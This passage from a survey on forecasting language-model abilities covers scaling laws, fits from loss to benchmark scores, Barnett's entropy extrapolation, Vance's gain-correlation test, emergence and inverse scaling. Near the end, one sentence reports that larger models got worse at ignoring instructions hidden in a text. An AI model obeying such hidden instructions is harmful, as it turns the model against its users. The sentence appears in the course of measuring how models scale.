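On logarithmic scales, the part of the loss above E therefore falls along a straight line as compute grows. Changing M moves the line up or down without changing its slope. To check this, Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three collections of web text. They fitted the curve to small models and used it to predict the loss of two larger ones: a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Both predictions were off by 0.7%, although the first model took 300 times as much compute as all the models used for the fit combined.

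OpenAI had already relied on such a curve for a much more expensive model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used this fit, without any results from the run, to predict the final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate. Such forecasts are useful to a company that can afford only one run of that size, because it cannot try out settings at full scale.

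Even the smooth curve for loss is specific to a particular way of training and a particular test text. When Gadre and colleagues trained models on filtered English text and measured their loss on computer code, the predictions often had large errors. Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter also deviated from the trend.

### Barnett's extrapolation

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, used record scores in text prediction to estimate when a language model would reach human level. His target came from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In the early 1950s Shannon had people guess each character of a text after seeing the previous 100, and concluded that English has an entropy of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Entropy here is the average surprise that remains for a perfect predictor, so a model's average loss can't fall below it.

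Barnett chose the lower figure, 0.6 bits per character. He acknowledged that a model that reached the true entropy would technically be superhuman, because nothing could predict the text better. Words in the Penn Treebank, an old and widely used benchmark of English text, average 5.6 characters, so 0.6 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity of about 10 per word. OpenAI's GPT-3 had reached a perplexity of 20.5 on this benchmark.

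He took the record results on eight text-prediction benchmarks from Papers with Code and fitted a straight line to each series of entropies over time. The first regression had one point for every new record. The second had one point every 14 days for the record at that date, so longer-lasting records counted more. The table shows when each line would cross 0.6 bits.

| Benchmark | One point per record | One point per fortnight |
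|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| enwik8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | November 2034 | April 2035 |

The first regression gives a mean date of December 2024 and a median of June 2022. The mean is two and a half years later because of the last two benchmarks. The second regression gives a mean of about January 2026 and a median near the end of 2024. Barnett summarised these dates as the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty. He did not present this forecast as his considered opinion, and he proposed several questions on the forecasting site Metaculus to test it.

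Several things contribute to the 13-year spread. Barnett applied one estimate of entropy to all eight benchmarks instead of measuring each text, though some texts are more repetitive than others. This cannot fully explain the spread, since the two Penn Treebank series use the same source but differ by ten years. Different systems set the records in those two series. Some record-holders had also trained on extra data, which Barnett thought one could reasonably call cheating. The benchmarks had as few as five results each, submitted by users of the website. For Text8 and the Hutter Prize, switching between the two regressions moves the date by almost three years.

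Extrapolating the loss along a straight line is also a problem. According to the scaling law, the part of the loss above E is proportional to C^−η, so if compute grows by a constant factor every year, this part shrinks by a constant percentage every year. The loss then approaches E more and more slowly without reaching it, whereas a straight line reaches E on a definite date and continues below it. A straight line therefore gives some of its least reliable dates for targets close to E. Barnett tried targets from 0.4 to 0.8 bits and found that most dates moved by a few years at most, but all of those trials also used straight lines.

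### Loss and abilities

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, argued in a discussion with Barnett that even exactly correct dates would have revealed little about what a model could do. Nobody could name the loss at which a model would start to write useful programs or learn a new task from a few examples. In his view, a model at 0.95 bits per character on the Penn Treebank was a toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless, and one at 0.80 was useful, but nobody could have predicted this from the numbers alone.

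Branwen suspected that the smooth curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves in a sudden jump. If so, a forecaster could predict the curve without knowing which ability will improve next.

The dispute had begun with GPT-3. Barnett did not find its Penn Treebank result very surprising, because he judged it to be only a year or two ahead of the existing trend. Branwen replied that people were surprised by the range of things GPT-3 could do, which the trend had not covered. Barnett pointed out that some measures of usefulness do track perplexity. Google's researchers had found an almost linear relation between the perplexity of their chatbot Meena and human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. Barnett expected most measurable abilities to behave similarly, with arithmetic as a possible exception, and asked critics to name jumps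 they would bet on.

Branwen's objection is correct about loss taken alone. Researchers can test whether it also rules out forecasts of measured abilities by recording the loss and task scores of many models and seeing how they relate.

### From compute to loss to score

To forecast a planned large model's score on a task, researchers usually train a set of small models with the same recipe and fit two curves. The first predicts loss from model size and data (or compute), and the second predicts the task score from loss. They then use the first curve to predict the large model's loss and the second to convert that loss into a score.

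Gadre and colleagues used the following second curve, where Err is the share of questions that a model gets wrong:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL).

A model with a very high loss has an error rate near ε. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. The three constants ε, k and γ are estimated from the small models. In terms of perplexity, the same relation is a power law, Err = ε − k × (perplexity)^−γ.

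They kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. They predicted their largest model's average error rate over these 17 tasks, as well as its error rates on some single tasks. That model has 6.9 billion parameters. The figures below are relative errors, so missing a true error rate of 40% by 4 points counts as a 10% error.

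| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

The averages are very close, but the 0.05% error is unlikely to be repeated, because it depended on including a model with 1.4 billion parameters when fitting the second curve. Without that model, the error rose to 10.64%. Fitting the second curve also took about 1,000 hours of processor time, compared with 100 for the loss curve. Most of the single-task forecasts have errors too large to be useful. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, an 80% error means predicting a failure rate of 54% or 6% when the true rate is 30%.

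An average score across several tasks is easier to forecast than a score on one task, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But people who want to know whether a model will answer science questions cannot use an average that also includes reading comprehension and bracket matching.

### The model ladder

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the scores of two models on individual tasks. One model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on about 5 trillion. To make the predictions, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of data for each size. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

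The main change from Gadre and colleagues was the kind of loss. Instead of the loss on general text, Bhagia and colleagues measured how improbable a model finds the correct answers to the task's own questions, in bits per byte of answer. They called this the task loss. The first curve is the familiar scaling law, and the second is a logistic curve from task loss to accuracy. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, the fitted curves are

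L = 0.72 + 405.66/N^0.40 + 10.16/D^0.15,

Accuracy = 1 − 0.46 / (1 + e^(−5.03 × (L − 0.96))).

The smaller target model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 0.90, which has three parts: 0.72 that would remain even with infinite size and data, 0.05 from its limited size, and 0.13 from its limited data. The second curve converts this loss to an accuracy of about 81%. Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast, made with unrounded constants, was 0.8 points off. With infinite size and data, the accuracy would be about 89%. This limit on PIQA accuracy applies only to the fitted recipe, because a different recipe has different constants.

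The table gives the errors on all eight tasks, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
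| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

These forecasts are good for half of the tasks, and they take a small fraction of the compute needed to train the model. The same procedure did badly on the two ARC tests, even though their questions look much like the others. On those tests, the first curve predicted too high a loss, which led the second to predict too low a score.

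Some forecasts are accurate partly by luck, because errors in the two steps can cancel. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that Bhagia and colleagues left out of their main eight tasks because it was noisy, the predicted loss for the smaller model was off by 11.4%. The second step was off by 4.3% even when given the true loss, yet the full forecast was off by only 1.8%. On Winogrande, the other task they left out, the second step was off by 23.7% and the full forecast by 8.9%.

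To identify in advance which tasks will be forecast poorly, Bhagia and colleagues proposed measuring how much the task loss fluctuates over the last ten saved versions of the largest of the small models. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, which has by far the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.33. The number of questions in a task may be a simpler guide. MMLU and HellaSwag each have over 10,000, while OpenBookQA has 500.

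Loss on general text worked surprisingly well as a substitute for the task loss. When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on C4, a collection of web pages, the errors in their tables averaged about 2.0 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger, both lower than with the task loss. They still preferred the task loss because it predicted scores better on MMLU and HellaSwag, the largest and least noisy tests, and because web text may have little to do with a new task in an unfamiliar field. Eight tasks and two target models are too few to show which loss is better.

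All of these forecasts depend on a test format in which researchers compute the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer and count the most probable one as its choice, without showing it a list of options. When models have to pick a letter from a list, they guess at random until they have several billion parameters, so the scores of smaller models show no trend to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues still predicted MMLU scores in the letter format to within half a point, but they needed data from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training run and the first quarter of the 13-billion-parameter model's. By then, the developer has already spent much of the training budget that a forecast should help to plan.

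The target models were also fairly small. When Bhagia and colleagues applied the same ladder to a model with 32 billion parameters, the errors grew, although the easy tasks were still easier to predict. Neither they nor Gadre and colleagues forecast scores after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Forecasts of record public scores would also need to cover that stage.

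### Probability on the wrong answers

A weakness in how multiple-choice tests are scored helps to explain such misses. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation that turns a model's predictions into a score. It starts with the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer and converts this into the probability itself. It then divides by the total probability of all the options. Finally, it records a 1 if the correct option has the largest share and a 0 otherwise.

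Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is harder to forecast from the loss on the correct answer because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If all of it goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same.

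Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers measured results by the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. When they divided that probability by the total for all the answer options, the share fell to 40%, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong lowered it again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

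Scoring with partial credit does not fix this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, followed compute more closely than accuracy did. But it could not recover the predictability lost in the division, because it also depends on the wrong options. They also argue that these fluctuations do not simply average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer.

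As a remedy, they propose forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute increases, which gives some hope. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and they did not show that such forecasts work.

Bhagia and colleagues' experiments partly test Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation. They replaced the task loss with one that also takes account of the wrong answers. The average relative error of the second step fell from 3.6% to 2.75%, as the explanation implies it should. But the average error of the full forecasts rose from about 4 points to about 5.

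The reason is that a small change in the new loss corresponds to a large change in accuracy. On PIQA, the loss is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%. A 0.6% error in the predicted loss of the 13-billion-parameter model became a 2.9% error in its predicted accuracy. Including the wrong answers in the loss therefore moved much of the difficulty from the second step to the first.

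The good results on MMLU also show that some benchmarks can be forecast despite the problem. Correlations for single questions show how noisy individual results are, but a forecaster needs the total over thousands of questions. With a fixed training recipe, that total can be quite regular even though the results on many single questions are not.

### How many tasks scale regularly?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data, including the 29 left out of the average, and sorted the plots of score against loss by shape. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the score improved smoothly and in a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, rose and fell, had no trend, was very noisy, or jumped after a flat stretch. The last pattern is close to what researchers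 call emergence.

This figure has become the standard evidence against forecasting scores from loss, but people sometimes read too much into it. Lourie and colleagues classified curves by shape rather than counting failed forecasts. They counted a sudden rise as irregular, yet a logistic curve such as Bhagia and colleagues' could in principle predict one if some of the small models' scores had already begun to rise. The sample also made irregular results more likely. Gadre and colleagues had excluded most of these tasks from their average because small models scored near chance on them, and none of their models had more than 6.9 billion parameters. A flat line may only mean that the models were too weak for the task.

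Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' data and a second set of experiments, DataDecide, and found clearly different trends on three of them. BoolQ had a trend in Gadre and colleagues' data but no visible one in DataDecide, because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two teams had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a trend found in one laboratory will hold in another.

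Lourie and colleagues' results on training data are a bigger problem for long-range forecasts. Researchers comparing models trained on different texts have to measure their losses on a common text, and the choice of that text can reverse the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama appeared to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the common text was C4, but later when it was a collection of computer code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 and different curves when it was measured on code. So no single relation between loss and score applies to every model.

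The relation is much more stable when the training data do not change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss continued to match ability across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even how text was split into tokens, as long as the data were the same. The method can therefore work for a developer planning the next model in a series, but it is of little use for forecasting the public record several years ahead, because many companies compete over that time and all of them change their data. Barnett's records came from such a mixture of systems.

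### Forecasts without loss

One response is to skip predicting the loss and fit accuracy directly to training compute, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does. Errors in the predicted loss then can't carry over into the predicted accuracy, and forecasters don't have to choose which text to measure the loss on. But a direct fit needs small models whose scores are already distinguishable from noise.

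Direct fits have had mixed results. Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from model size and amount of data in one step, and they report average errors of more than 30 points. On half of the tasks the errors were no higher than with their two-step method, so the errors on the other half must have been very large. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not depend on model size. The one-step fit had to estimate seven constants from 16 finished models, whereas the second step of the two-step method could use about 1,400 intermediate versions of those models. The failure is therefore evidence against fitting a complicated formula to few points, but only weak evidence against direct fits in general.

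A newer proposal is to measure predictions on more carefully chosen text. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a worked solution to a problem, written by a human expert or a stronger model, and record how well it predicts each token. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. Besides the loss, the measurements include how often the solution's next token is among the model's top few guesses and how uncertain the model is about each token. Patel and colleagues combine ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare tokens more weight, to make 80 proxy metrics.

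To test whether these proxies help forecasts, they used saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented model, on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They fitted curves to versions from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. For each benchmark, they chose the one of the 80 proxies that extrapolated best within those first 80,000 steps. The table compares the chosen proxy's forecast errors, in percentage points, with those of a curve that predicts accuracy from loss on general web text and one that predicts it directly from compute.

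| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

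The proxies halved the average error, and the direct fit from compute did slightly better than the fit from loss. But the proxies were the best predictors on only five benchmarks, while loss was best on three and compute on two. Patel and colleagues describe the proxies as comparable on the other benchmarks, but the proxy prediction missed by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, where the compute prediction was almost exactly right, and by 4.9 points on ARC-Easy, where the loss prediction missed by 0.1. Each error comes from one prediction for one training run, so an error of 0.0 is as likely to come from luck as from a good method.

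The test also appears to use the loss and the proxy measured at the final step. A real forecaster would not have these yet and would know only the compute in advance. Patel and colleagues did find that proxies follow smooth power laws during training. Power laws fitted to the first 350,000 steps predicted the proxies' values at about four times the compute with an average error of 3% of their range, but this was a shorter extrapolation than the 18-fold test.

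The clearest result in favour of proxies comes from ranking existing models. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They tuned a combination of proxies on four of the tests and applied it to the other two, where its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation for loss on general web text was 0.36. The models differed in their training data and later training, and Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that loss would do badly under those conditions.

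Proxy metrics have not yet been shown to work in the cases that matter most for forecasting the state of the art. Patel and colleagues extrapolated along one run of one model, not from small models to larger ones. They tested only multiple-choice questions, not translation, open-ended writing or tasks in which a model uses tools. No single proxy was best in every case, and they did not check how much the results depend on the rules for choosing a proxy. The method also requires worked solutions, which people can supply more easily for exam questions than for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

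## How much do trends differ from one language task to another?

An average over many language tasks can rise smoothly while scores on the individual tasks follow quite different trends. These differences are easy to see in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its tasks include guessing a film from a string of emoji, unscrambling the letters of a word, finding a checkmate in one move and answering questions about cryobiology in Spanish. Some tasks are multiple-choice, some accept only an exact answer, and others give partial credit. One task about logical arguments has only 32 questions.

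In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand according to how scores changed with scale, meaning model size and training compute. They used results for OpenAI's GPT-3 and two Google model families, LaMDA and PaLM. The table counts the tasks on their lists.

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose steadily | 58 | Simple arithmetic, general knowledge, unit conversion |
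| Stayed near chance, then rose well above it | 67 | Modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, films in emoji |
| Stayed near chance in every model | 45 | Multistep arithmetic, sudoku, checkmate in one move |
| Above chance but unrelated to scale | 27 | Persian idioms, spelling bee |
| Fell | 5 | Film recommendation |
| Too little data, or no clear group | 8 | Suicide risk |

A task's subject does not predict its group well, since arithmetic tasks appear in each of the first three rows. Wei and colleagues looked for patterns using the keywords contributors had attached to their tasks, but found no clear ones. Sudden rises were most common in tasks about analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotions, and fairly rare in arithmetic, where researchers had first noticed them.

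The labels depend partly on judgement, because two of the researchers decided what counted as "near chance". They also describe models from 2022. The flat group includes Python programming challenges, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet later resolved most of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with the best public harness.

### Does one gain predict the next?

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Alyssa Vance (2022) used published scores to test whether a task's most recent gain predicts its next one. A task that improved quickly between a small model and a medium one may be easy, in which case it should improve quickly again.

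Vance compared gains on about 60 BIG-bench tasks across different sizes of DeepMind's model Gopher. The correlation between a task's gain from a small version to the 7-billion-parameter version and its gain from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters was about zero. The result was the same for the 57 topics of MMLU, a set of exam questions. It was also the same when she compared gains within the Gopher family with gains from Gopher to DeepMind's Chinchilla, although Chinchilla is not really the next size up, because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used similar compute but trained on much more text.

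Across BIG-bench tasks, PaLM's performance gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in its gain from 62 to 540 billion (R-squared of 0.04). The result was similar on about 30 other language tasks.

Vance found this puzzling because neither obvious explanation fits. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the two gains should be positively correlated. If the scores are mostly noise, the correlation should be negative, because a medium model that happens to do well on a task makes the first gain look too large and the second too small.

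The algebra is short. Suppose each task has a true gain that is the same at both steps and varies between tasks with variance τ², and each score has an independent random error with variance σ². The correlation between the two measured gains is then

(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²).

The correlation between tasks' gains in one period and their gains in the next is 1 if the tasks have different steady trends and their scores contain no noise. It is −0.5 if the tasks share the same trend and their gains differ only because of noise. It is zero only when the variance of the trends equals the variance of the noise. Vance simulated 60 tasks with various amounts of noise and found that a correlation of exactly zero was unusual. She thought it unlikely that the effects of trend differences and noise would cancel out every time.

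But the balance doesn't have to be exact. With 60 tasks, a measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so a result near zero is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.25. According to the formula, τ² could then be anything from 0.4 to 2 times σ². Tasks could therefore really differ, with noise of similar size hiding the differences.

### Objections to Vance's test

Gwern Branwen objected that the 60 tasks are not 60 independent tests, because the same three models produced all the scores and each model has quirks that affect many tasks. He also thought that two models an order of magnitude apart were too few to reveal a trend, and that a forecaster should plot many models over several orders of magnitude.

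Other commenters pointed to small test sets. Many MMLU topics have only about 100 questions, though one has 1,534. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). On a 1,000-question test, a score of 27% has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the next model scores 28%, the 1-point gain has a standard error of about 2 points, assuming independent errors. The true change could easily be a fall of 2 points or a rise of 4, so the result is very weak evidence about the trend. On a 100-question topic, the standard error of the gain is over 6 points. A test would need about 16,000 questions for a 1-point gain to be twice its standard error.

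Noise matters most near the chance level, where real gains are small. On MMLU, versions of Gopher with up to 7 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing, so Vance's first gain was largely noise. A commenter named Tamay found that the correlation became negative for still smaller versions of Gopher, as expected if their scores differed mainly by luck. Vance agreed that this could explain the result for the smallest models, but maintained that it could not explain a correlation of zero for the larger ones.

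Several people suggested using logits instead of percentages. Vance reran the Gopher comparisons this way and still found no correlation. For MMLU she first subtracted 14 points, the lowest score any model had earned on any topic. She also noted that few scores exceeded 90%, so the ceiling had little effect on the results.

Logits don't remove noise, however, and they magnify it near the chance level. With a floor of 25%, a rise from 27% to 28% is as large on the logit scale as a rise from 50% to 57%, and a score below the floor, such as 24%, has no logit. Vance's lower floor avoids this problem but treats random guessing as some progress. PaLM's scores were further from chance, and one commenter found a positive correlation there, especially with logits or error rates. Another got slightly better predictions by adjusting the floor and ceiling, but they were still poor.

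One objection is that the correlation between tasks' first and second gains can be near zero even without noise. Suppose every task follows a perfect logistic curve, with most of the rise within a tenfold range of model size, and tasks differ only in where the rise begins. A task with its midpoint at 30 billion parameters will be 6% of the way up at 7 billion and 99% at 280 billion, so its first gain is tiny and its second is large. A task with its midpoint at 2 billion will be over 90% of the way up at 7 billion and have little left to gain. A mixture of such tasks can produce the near-zero correlation. Measurements at more sizes would reveal the curves, but outsiders usually see only the few sizes that a company publishes.

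Vance's test is good evidence that one earlier gain, measured between widely spaced models, is nearly useless for predicting the next. But it doesn't justify the word "impossible" in her title, because forecasters can also use more model sizes or results on other tasks, as *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) does for BIG-bench.

### Emergence

If scores on many tasks stay flat and then rise steeply, a forecaster who sees only the flat stretch will miss the rise. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion.

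A lack of progress on a benchmark can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did much better than chance without that change. GPT-3's scores gave no sign that more scale would be enough.

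The model size at which an ability appears can also differ between model families, so a threshold measured in one family does not reliably predict the threshold in another. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

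### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a model gets each of an answer's L steps right independently with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts, its expected score is p^L. The table shows the result for ten steps.

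| Accuracy per step | Score when all ten steps must be right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a task requires ten independent steps and all must be correct, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per step appears to have learned almost nothing. A smaller improvement, from 80% to 95%, raises its score from about 11% to 60%. Small test sets make the contrast sharper. On 100 questions, a model with 60% accuracy per step has a better than even chance of getting none right, so it can appear completely unable to do the task.

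Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted how many symbols were wrong in each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the scores fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

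Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Jason Wei had identified by hand in BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. But these metrics are very common, and if BIG-bench uses them for most tasks, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. For LaMDA, the jumps in performance disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities.

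To find possible jumps automatically, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score from BIG-bench's creators. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) calls it breakthroughness and gives the formula

B = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps),

where a step is the change from one model to the next larger one. The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. Scores of 25, 26, 25, 27 and 60% give B = 22, while a steady climb through 25, 34, 43, 52 and 60% gives 3.9. But scores of 25, 27, 24, 28 and 60% give only 10. The jump is almost the same, and the early scores differ by no more than one would expect from noise on a 1,000-question test.

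Forecasters should extrapolate accuracy per step where they can measure it, and then convert it into the final score. If accuracy per step has risen from 80% to 85% to 90%, continuing the trend gives 95%, which converts to an exact-match score of 60%. Repeating the last gain in exact-match scores, from 20% to 35%, gives only 50%.

### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the reported cases of emergent abilities in language models might come from the analysis, though they did not claim that such abilities are impossible. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete, because performance on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers still jumped under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one of these metrics, ROUGE-L-Sum, is very sensitive to small changes in the error rate.

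Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks. The loss improved even among models that scored near chance, which supports the metric argument. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss began to improve faster at about the point where the scores jumped. The improvement in loss did not indicate in advance where the jump would come.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides stronger evidence against the view that emergent abilities are purely a result of the choice of metric. It tracks saved versions of models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three measures began to improve only once the loss on general text fell below a certain level.

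Some thresholds may come from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing the metric would not make a model with too few layers succeed. The task is artificial, and it is unclear how many ordinary language tasks have such a strict requirement.

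Evidence from within training runs is mixed on whether performance improves smoothly or suddenly. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that performance improved smoothly during training on tasks where it jumped between finished models, although a single task's curve was hard to predict. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that several continuous measures jumped together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

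Forecasters can predict a jump without settling whether it is "real". A user who needs a correct ten-step calculation cares about the exact-match score, even if accuracy per step improves more smoothly. A task that looks emergent in one study may be predictable in another. Wei and colleagues listed MMLU and Social IQa as emergent, but the model ladder of Bhagia and colleagues predicted both to within 2 points by using a different answer format and many small models.

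### Scores that fall with scale

A few tasks get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, but none met their criteria for the $100,000 grand prize. The contest measured the probability that models gave to answers instead of counting correct ones, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot easily explain the drops in performance. Inverse scaling seems to be uncommon, since only 5 of the 210 BIG-bench tasks on Wei and colleagues' lists got worse with scale.

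McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- Larger models rely more on memorised text. When told to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, they correct the mistake more often than small models do.
- They imitate bad reasoning in their training data. One task requires the model to infer from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false.
- They solve an easier task instead of the real one. In questions that contain an added "not", a model may answer the original question.
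- They draw the wrong lesson from correct examples. In one task, every example of a good bet also happened to win, so a model may judge the next bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

Scores that fall as models grow do not always keep falling. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. Its largest version took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, scores fell throughout on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor, medium models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore it, but they did not test this explanation. Each PaLM curve has only four points, and the largest model often scored no better than the smallest.

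McKenzie and colleagues found that as models got larger, they first improved and then got worse on a task that required ignoring instructions hidden in a text. A trend among small models can therefore reverse among larger ones.

The prompt can also change a trend's direction. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, the four falling trends became flat or U-shaped. With an example that also explained the reasoning, scores on several tasks rose steadily with size. On the "if P then Q" task, scores were close to 100% for models of every size.

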